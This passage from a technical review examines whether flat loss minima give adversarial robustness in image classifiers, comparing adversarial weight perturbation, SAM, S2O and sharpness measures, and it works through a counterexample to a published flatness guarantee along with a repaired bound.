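| Weight averaging | 90.0% | 40.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 47.0% |
| Extra unlabelled pictures | 56.8% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% |

By both measures, AWP found a flatter solution than plain adversarial training. But when Stutz and colleagues plotted the loss in adversarial weight directions, the AWP network looked particularly sharp. The plots may disagree with the measures because they cover larger weight changes, up to 2.5% of each layer's size. That is about 33 times the limit used for the worst-case measure and five times the γ of 0.005 that Wu and colleagues used. AWP discourages a steep rise in the loss only within its own limit, so the loss can still climb quickly beyond it. Stutz and colleagues conclude that plots don't give an objective picture of flatness.

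Even by the worst-case measure, AutoAugment found a flatter solution than AWP. Its worst rise in loss was about a quarter of AWP's, and its robust accuracy was about the same. AutoAugment alters only the training images, so a developer can get a flat solution without perturbing the weights.

AWP reduced the robust generalisation gap from 52.1 points to 11.2. Most of that reduction came from a 32.4-point fall in robust accuracy on training data, which does not make the network more useful. Robust accuracy on test data rose by 8.5 points. With early stopping, AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training shrank to one point. Stutz and colleagues measured this on 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the advantage could be zero or several points. Wu and colleagues' gain of 2.6 points over the best plain network is stronger evidence because it averages five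 runs that varied little.

### Perturbing some layers more than others

AWP applies the same relative limit to every layer. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that the early layers need larger perturbations when the training attack is FGSM. Training with FGSM takes less computation than training with PGD, but it can fail suddenly. Within a few updates, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, although the network still withstands FGSM.

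Lin and colleagues traced this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, through the layers of a ResNet-18 trained with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive to random weight changes than the late ones. During the collapse, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted. Their largest singular values, which measure how much a layer can stretch its input, nearly tripled. The researchers suggest that the network comes to rely on a few large early weights that block FGSM attacks without giving real robustness.

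To test this, they removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. This lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights had almost no effect, and removing large weights from the last few layers had less effect than removing them from the first five. These results are good evidence that the large early weights provide the false protection. But 2.65% is still very low, so removing those weights didn't undo most of the damage.

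Their method, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), sets the size of the change in layer l of a network with L layers to

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where β sets the overall size and κ controls how it varies between layers. With 17 layers and κ = 1, the first layer gets the full β, the fourth about half of it, and the last only 2%.

LAP differs from AWP in two other ways. It uses one gradient calculation for both the input change and the weight change, so the weight change takes no extra pass through the network. This works only if the weight change is small enough that an attack designed for the original weights still succeeds. LAP also never subtracts the weight change after the update, so the changes accumulate from step to step. This is meant to stop the network from settling on any particular shortcut. Lin and colleagues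 report that the method prevents the collapse and improves robustness, even under unusually large attack limits.

GRACE, the CLIP fine-tuning method described earlier, chooses the layers by their curvature. It confines each weight change to a small set of directions and allows more directions in layers where the loss curves more steeply. Chopra and colleagues tested the parts of GRACE separately, using a score that averages accuracy on attacked pictures and on unusually hard natural ones.

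| Fine-tuning on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on unfamiliar sources | Adversarial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight changes | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| Weight changes, same number of directions in each layer | 71.0% | 53.0% | 17.2% |
| Weight changes, more directions where curvature is high | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |

The increase from 8.2% to 17.2% can't be attributed to the weight perturbations alone, because that part of the method also perturbs the input images. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, in which adapting the weight perturbations to each layer's curvature raised the adversarial score by five points and recovered most of the lost ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that a uniform limit across layers needlessly lowers both, at least when fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

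### Penalising correlated weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound for correlated weight noise, whereas the bound behind AWP uses noise that is independent in each weight. The new bound contains extra terms that grow as the correlations become stronger. Their method, second-order statistics optimisation (S²O), therefore adds a penalty on an estimate of these correlations to the training loss. To save time, they estimate the correlations only for the last layer, from how its input activations vary together.

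This theory only weakly justifies the penalty. Anyone applying a PAC-Bayes bound can choose independent noise for any trained network, and that choice minimises the extra terms. Reducing the estimated correlations during training therefore doesn't improve on the guarantee that independent noise would already provide for the same network.

S²O helped moderately in experiments. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a penalty weight of 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 82.4% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.3%, while training took about 20% longer. A weight of 0.3 almost halved the robust generalisation gap under PGD, from 9.6 points to 5.1, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 46.5%.

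Jin and colleagues also combined S²O with TRADES and AWP. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.9% / 48.6% | 84.0% / 52.7% | 60.4% / 26.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 82.3% / 51.7% | 85.0% / 56.2% | 60.3% / 28.5% |
| TRADES with S²O | 84.2% / 49.5% | 85.7% / 54.1% | 63.4% / 27.6% |
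| TRADES with both | 83.8% / 52.4% | 86.0% / 55.9% | 64.2% / 29.9% |

Robust accuracy was higher with AWP than with S²O in all three cases, and clean accuracy was higher with S²O. Using both gave clean accuracy 1.0 to 3.9 points higher than AWP alone. It also raised robust accuracy in two cases, but lowered it slightly, from 56.2% to 55.9%, on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet.

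## Does a flat solution guarantee robustness?

Adversarial weight perturbation changes both the inputs and the weights during training, so its results don't show what flatness achieves alone. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes only the weights. It usually raises clean accuracy and makes networks harder to fool with very small attacks, but they remain far less robust than adversarially trained ones. No proof guarantees even this limited gain in robustness. A 2025 argument that flatness limits the damage from an attack omits a term that can be much larger than the rest, and its measure of sharpness is close to zero for confident predictions, even wrong ones.

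### How SAM works

SAM looks for weights w around which the loss stays low everywhere within a distance ρ:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(w+v)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

The last term discourages large weights. Each training step computes two gradients, as in adversarial weight perturbation but on clean inputs. The first, g, gives the weight change v = ρg/‖g‖. The second, taken at w + v, is used to update w. An exact calculation would also account for how v depends on w, but *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* omits this dependence, and including it made the results worse in an initial test.

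SAM favours flat solutions because it measures the gradient a distance ρ further up the slope. For a single weight w, the loss ½λw² forms a narrow valley when λ = 200 and a wide one when λ = 2. Near the bottom, the ordinary gradient is almost zero in both, but with ρ = 0.05 the gradient SAM measures is about 10 in the narrow valley and 0.1 in the wide one. The weight therefore keeps bouncing from side to side in the narrow valley but hardly moves in the wide one.

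The second gradient doubles the computation in each step. For a fair comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary training for twice as many passes and kept the better of its results. The table shows some of the test errors.

| Network and data augmentation | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic, 200 passes | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
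| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 passes | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

SAM reduced the error even for networks that already used strong augmentation. It worked better when each processor calculated its own weight perturbation v from its share of the batch than when they all shared one.

SAM's ρ is a fixed length, whereas adversarial weight perturbation limits the change to a fraction of each layer's size. SAM can therefore treat two networks differently even though they compute the same function. In the earlier example with output b·max(0, ax), the worst weight change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 when a = b = 1 but by about 1 when a = 10 and b = 0.1.

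### SAM under attack

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) used ten-step PGD to attack ResNet-18 networks trained with SAM on clean images only. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where a larger ρ means that SAM perturbs the weights more during training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 32/255 |
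|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy under the L-infinity attack at 1/255 by 16.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. But this attack is much weaker than the usual ones. Raising the limit from 1/255 to 2/255 cut the SAM network's accuracy from 56.1% to 15.6%, so accuracy would probably be very low at 8/255.

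Wei and colleagues suggest SAM as a less compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training when a developer can't accept a loss of clean accuracy. The fourth row weakens that case on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with a very small perturbation limit lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with ordinary training, and the network withstood four times as many attacks at 2/255 as the best SAM network. SAM's main advantage there is that it only doubles the computation of ordinary training, while the ten-step attack multiplies it by about ten.

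The case for SAM is stronger on CIFAR-100. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5. SAM with ρ = 0.4 gave 78.7% clean and 25.4% robust accuracy, compared with 76.5% and 11.4% for ordinary gradient descent. Adversarial training with a limit of 16/255 gave 74.3% and 57.9%, more than doubling SAM's robust accuracy but lowering clean accuracy by 4.4 points.

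Zhang and colleagues highlight a larger gain, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with Adam, and that network was less robust than one trained with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy under the same attack from 31.7% to 51.8%, while adversarial training with an L2 limit of 128/255 reached 84.8%. The paper gives both 47.8% and 57.8% for SAM with ρ = 0.3, and 47.8% fits the results for neighbouring values of ρ better.

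In tests on film reviews, SAM also made DistilBERT, a small language model, more robust to attacks that replace whole words, which are more realistic than small changes to word embeddings. SAM lowered the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The second attack therefore still succeeded in most cases.

### Are weight changes and input changes equivalent?

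Both papers explain SAM's robustness by a duality between inputs and weights. If a layer computes Wx, an input change δ adds Wδ to its output, and a weight change V adds Vx. Since both changes alter the layer's output, a network that tolerates one might also tolerate the other.

For the linear classifier from the first section, with weights w = (2, −1) and input x = (1, 0.5), input changes and weight changes affect the margin in exactly symmetric ways. An attacker who can change each input value by ε can lower the margin by ε(2 + 1) = 3ε. One who can change each weight by ε can lower it by ε(1 + 0.5) = 1.5ε, which is the same formula with w and x exchanged. Every input attack also has an equivalent weight change. For example, changing the input by (−0.4, 0.4) lowers the margin by 1.2, and so does changing the weights by (−0.96, −0.48).

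But resistance to weight changes doesn't ensure resistance to input changes. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the margin from 1.5 to 15, so an attacker must change each weight by 10 instead of 1 to flip the label. Changing each input value by 0.5 still flips it, because the effect of an input change also grows tenfold. SAM's penalty on large weights discourages this scaling, but the example shows that the duality can't guarantee robustness.

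SAM also applies one weight change to a whole batch, while an attacker can change each picture differently. A weight change that raises the loss on one picture may lower it on another, so SAM's worst change for the batch can raise the loss on a given picture much less than the worst attack on that picture would.

Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues support the argument with Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, in which the strong feature has accuracy p and the d weak ones have mean ±η. They fix the weights on the weak features at 1. The most accurate classifier then gives the strong feature the weight

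$$w_1=\frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adversarial training with a limit ε below η replaces η with η − ε. For p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.015, this doubles the strong feature's weight from 49 to 98. The papers conclude that SAM also increases this weight, by a factor of about 1 + 2ε²/3, where ε is now the largest change to the weight.

The 2023 paper's factor for how much SAM raises the weight is far too large, because its proof replaces e^(−w²/2d) with e^(−w²), which removes d, the number of weak features, from the result. With the original expression, the factor is about 1 + ε²/(3d). For d = 10,000 and ε = 1, SAM raises the weight by 0.003%, whereas the published formula gives 67%. SAM shifts the classifier towards the strong feature in this task, but by far too little to explain the measured gains in robustness.

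### Robustness to changes in the weights

Resistance to weight changes is useful in its own right, for example when a developer stores weights with fewer digits or when an attacker flips bits in a computer's memory. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, extended the calculation for weight changes in a linear classifier to networks with L layers. If each weight in a hidden layer N can change by ε, the difference between the scores of labels i and j changes by at most

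$$\varepsilon\,\|z\|_1\left(\prod_{m=N+1}^{L-1} a_m\right)\|W_i-W_j\|_1.$$

Here z is the input to layer N, a_m is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit in layer m, and W_i and W_j are the last layer's weights for the two labels. Each unit in layer N changes by at most ε‖z‖₁, and every later layer can magnify that change. Suppose ε = 0.01, ‖z‖₁ = 10, two later layers have a_m = 5, and the last factor is 4. The score difference can change by as much as 10, although no weight has moved by more than 0.01.

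Tsai and colleagues also proved a bound on the generalisation gap under such weight changes, which grows with a similar product of weight sizes. They therefore added penalties to the training loss for the possible change in the scores and for large weights. On MNIST, they plotted accuracy against the size of the weight attack, and the area under this curve was about twice as large with the penalties as with ordinary training. When they stored each weight with only two bits, the network trained with the penalties lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one.

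One paper calls its generalisation bounds non-vacuous because they shrink as the training set grows. This is weaker than the usual meaning of the term, since a shrinking bound can still be above 100%. The paper also tested attacks on the weights, not the inputs, so its results don't show that the method protects against adversarial images.

### Data augmentation and flat minima

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extended the duality to nonlinear networks. They approximate the network by a linear function for small changes. For each picture, any weight change of length γ then has the same effect on the output as some input change of length at most

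$$\gamma\,\max_x\frac{\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}}{\sigma^{x}_{\min}},$$

where σ^θ_max is the largest factor by which a weight change can affect the output and σ^x_min the smallest such factor for an input change. A similar formula converts input changes into weight changes. Yoo and Yoon conclude that stability in either space produces stability in the other.

The argument holds only from robustness to flatness. If the loss stays low for all small changes to every training picture, it also stays low when the weights change slightly, because the weight change has the same effect on each picture's loss as one of those small changes to the picture. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made solutions flatter.

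A flat solution doesn't guarantee robustness, because flatness concerns the average loss over all pictures. An attack on one picture corresponds to a weight change that may raise the loss on only that picture. If the loss rises by 10 on one picture out of 1,000 and stays the same on the others, the average rises by only 0.01, so the solution looks flat even though the attack succeeds. This problem would disappear if the average loss stayed at exactly zero, but cross-entropy loss can't reach zero with finite weights.

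Yoo and Yoon use the sound direction to explain data augmentation. If an augmentation produces pictures throughout a small region around each original, training lowers the loss in that region and should lead to a flatter solution. They trained WideResNets with five augmentation methods and measured how often each produced a picture within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results, using Keskar and colleagues' sharpness score. The last three columns give test errors.

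| Augmentation | Pictures within 0.5 | Sharpness | Error, noise and blur etc. | Error, L2 attack | Error, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | – | 9.0 | 59.1% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 8.4 | 42.6% | 92.8% | 99.7% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 8.0 | 46.6% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 8.0 | 35.1% | 90.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 13.5 | 62.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
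| StyleAugment | 0 | 42.8 | 70.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The three methods that produced more than a negligible share of nearby pictures led to flatter solutions and lower errors on damaged pictures. Yoo and Yoon also report that a higher density of nearby pictures gives a larger improvement, but PixMix produced far fewer nearby pictures than AugMix and still had lower errors in all three tests.

The flatter solutions gave little protection against the L-infinity attack, which fooled every network on more than 99% of images (see the L-infinity column). Augmentation may well lead to a flatter solution and help a network handle ordinary image damage, but the network still needs adversarial training to withstand an L-infinity attack.

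### Does flatness predict accuracy?

SAM's success suggests that flatter networks are generally more accurate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this on several large collections of networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change in proportion to that weight's size and so avoids the rescaling problem. They compared sharpness with test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures rank all networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.

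If flatness predicted accuracy, the correlation between sharpness and error would be clearly positive. In most of their tests it was not:

- For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness didn't identify the most accurate ones. On drawings, sketches and unusually hard photographs, flatter models consistently had higher errors.
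- For 50 BERT language models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, the correlation was never above 0.04. Yet on one set of unfamiliar sentences, their errors ranged from about 45% to 95%.

The researchers then trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, where earlier studies had found a positive link. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones had lower errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for the scale of the output scores. For transformers it was as low as −0.68.

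The learning rate may explain why flatness correlates with better accuracy in some cases and worse accuracy in others. In these experiments, higher learning rates led to flatter networks. A high rate can also make a ResNet trained from scratch more accurate, but it can make a fine-tuned CLIP model less accurate by destroying useful features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a simple model in which the best sharpness measure depends on the data. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient β_i, which is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have lower average-case sharpness than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), 1 against 2, but higher worst-case sharpness, 1 against 0.5. Average-case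 sharpness therefore favours the better model when only the first input matters, while worst-case sharpness favours the better model when all four matter equally.

None of this contradicts the gains from SAM, because SAM changes how a network learns as well as how flat its solution is. The study also measured accuracy on natural data, not under attack. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks with a flatter loss under attack tended to be more robust, but that correlation doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular network or picture.

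### Why confident predictions look flat

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to derive such a guarantee. They use a measure called relative sharpness, which multiplies the squared size of the last layer's weights W by the trace of the Hessian for those weights (the sum of its eigenvalues). For one picture, the cross-entropy loss gives

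$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\;\|h\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

Here h is the feature vector entering the last layer, and p_j is the probability the network gives to label j. The product of the first two factors avoids the usual rescaling problem, since doubling the features and halving the weights leaves it unchanged. The last factor measures lack of confidence. With two labels, it is 0.5 when both have probability 0.5, and 0.02 when one has probability 0.99.

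As with curvature in the inputs, a network can therefore look flatter just by becoming more confident. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one scores 2 points higher than the other. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 makes ‖W‖² 25 times as large but still cuts κ by a factor of about 90.

Walter and colleagues used this scaling to test how flatness affects the loss under attack. They multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and measured the loss along the paths of a very weak PGD attack. Larger factors usually made the loss rise less. With a factor of 50, the loss for one example stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. They call the area before this point a basin, and they found wider basins around images where the original network had lower sharpness.

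Flat basins show that the loss is robust, but not that the predicted label is. Multiplying all the output scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so a scaled network misclassifies exactly the same images as the original. Scaling can therefore remove nearly all the sharpness while leaving the network vulnerable to the same attacks.

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness during a stronger attack with the usual limit of 8/255. Sharpness rose at first, peaked near the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in a wrong label. They call this flat region the "Uncanny Valley". They conclude that flatness gives local robustness around a picture but can't ensure global robustness, because an attack can cross the sharp boundary and reach another flat region.

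A calculation with two labels reproduces this path. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the correct label's lead shrinks.

| Lead of the correct label's score | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Slope | Lack of confidence, Σp(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.00009 |

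The formula for sharpness contains the predicted probabilities but not the correct label, so sharpness is the same for a confident correct answer (a lead of 5) as for an equally confident mistake (a lead of −5).

The name "valley" is misleading, because the loss for the correct label is steep there, with a slope close to its maximum. This loss has little curvature because it rises in an almost straight line. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in the valley, but this is true only of the loss for the label the network predicts.

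### The missing first-order term

The proposed guarantee also neglects the slope. Walter and colleagues first assume that the layers before the last one magnify an input change of length δ by at most L, and that the feature vector has a length of at least r. They then use the duality argument to turn the change in the features into a change in the last layer's weights, with a relative size of at most Δ = Lδ/r. The resulting rise in the loss is at most

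$$\Delta\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W \ell\|+\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa+\text{a remainder of order }\Delta^3.$$

The first term depends on the slope and the second depends on sharpness. Walter and colleagues drop the first term because the trained network is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. They solve the remaining expression for the largest δ that keeps the rise in loss within a chosen tolerance.

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) pointed out that this step confuses the average gradient with the gradient for each example. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of different examples can cancel without each being zero. With cross-entropy and non-zero features, the gradient for a single example is never zero at finite weights, because greater confidence in the correct class would always lower its loss.

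The guarantee can fail on a dataset of just three examples. All three have the input x = 1, but two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The last layer has one weight for each label, and the features are the input itself, so L = 1. The average loss is lowest when label 1 has a probability of 2/3, for example with a weight of 0 for label 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693) for label 1. The gradients of the three losses with respect to label 1's score are then −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which add up to zero even though none is zero.

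Now change the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises from ln(1 + 2⁻¹) to ln(1 + 2^(−0.99)), an increase of 0.00232. To apply the published bound, we need

$$\kappa=(\ln 2)^2\times 1^2\times\left(1-\tfrac49-\tfrac19\right)=0.2135.$$

With δ = 0.01 and r = 0.99, the sharpness term is 0.0000109 and the remainder adds less than 0.0000001. The bound therefore allows a rise of about 0.000011, but the actual rise is more than 210 times as large. Almost all of it comes from the slope term, which the bound omits and which is ⅓ × 0.693 × 0.01 = 0.00231.

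For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published formula guarantees that no change up to 0.0299 raises the loss by more than the tolerance. The change of 0.01 is well within this limit, yet it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. This disproves the guarantee, but the change is not a successful attack in the usual sense because the network still predicts label 1.

### A repaired bound

Opazo replaced the guarantee with one that keeps the slope. If d is a change to the features, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the last layer's weight vectors for any two labels, then

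$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2.$$

The second term follows from a bound on variance. The curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance, under the predicted probabilities, of a quantity with one value per label. These values span a range of at most D, so their variance is at most D²/4. Half of this gives the D²/8 in the formula.

In the three-example dataset, ‖g‖ = 0.231 and D = 0.693. For a change of 0.01, the bound is 0.002317 and the actual rise is 0.002316. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the largest change the bound certifies is 0.00043, about a seventieth of the published radius.

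The missing slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo shifted the features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the shift was 0.1% of the features' length, the slope term was typically about 11 times as large as the sharpness term. The actual rise in loss exceeded the sharpness term for every image. The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements, but it was typically 38 times the actual rise when the shift reached 1%.

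These tests changed the features directly. To turn the repaired bound into a guarantee for pictures, a developer would also need a reliable limit on how much the earlier layers magnify an input change. For deep networks, the provable limits are often so large that the guaranteed radius would be tiny.

Opazo found a separate problem with relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to every label's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes ‖W‖². In the three-example dataset, adding 10 to both weights makes κ about 450 times as large. Subtracting the average weight vector from every label's weights removes this ambiguity. The effect was small in ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNets, whose sharpness was only 10% to 12% higher than the corrected value at the start of one experiment. The ambiguity makes sharpness hard to compare between networks, but the guarantee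 fails for a different reason.

### Which findings survive?

Opazo's counterexample refutes the claim that low relative sharpness at a minimum of the training loss guarantees a certain radius of robustness. A valid guarantee must also limit the gradient for the individual image. This gradient is small for a confident correct prediction, so Walter and colleagues' idea that such predictions are locally stable remains reasonable. In the repaired bound, however, this stability depends on low sharpness, a small gradient, and limited differences between the last layer's weights.

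The formula for relative sharpness still holds for a given set of weights and explains why confidence makes a network look flat. The measurements along the attack paths don't rely on the guarantee either. Attacks can end where the network is confidently wrong and the loss has almost no curvature, although the loss for the correct label is steep there.

The basin measurements from the scaling experiment are still valid, but neither bound explains them well. The published bound lacks the slope term. In the repaired bound, multiplying the last layer's weights by 50 also multiplies D by 50. Once the gradient is negligible, the certified radius for a tolerance t is about 2√(2t)/D, so further scaling shrinks it, while the measured basins grow wider. The repaired bound has to allow for the greatest possible curvature anywhere, including at the decision boundary, even for an image far from that boundary.
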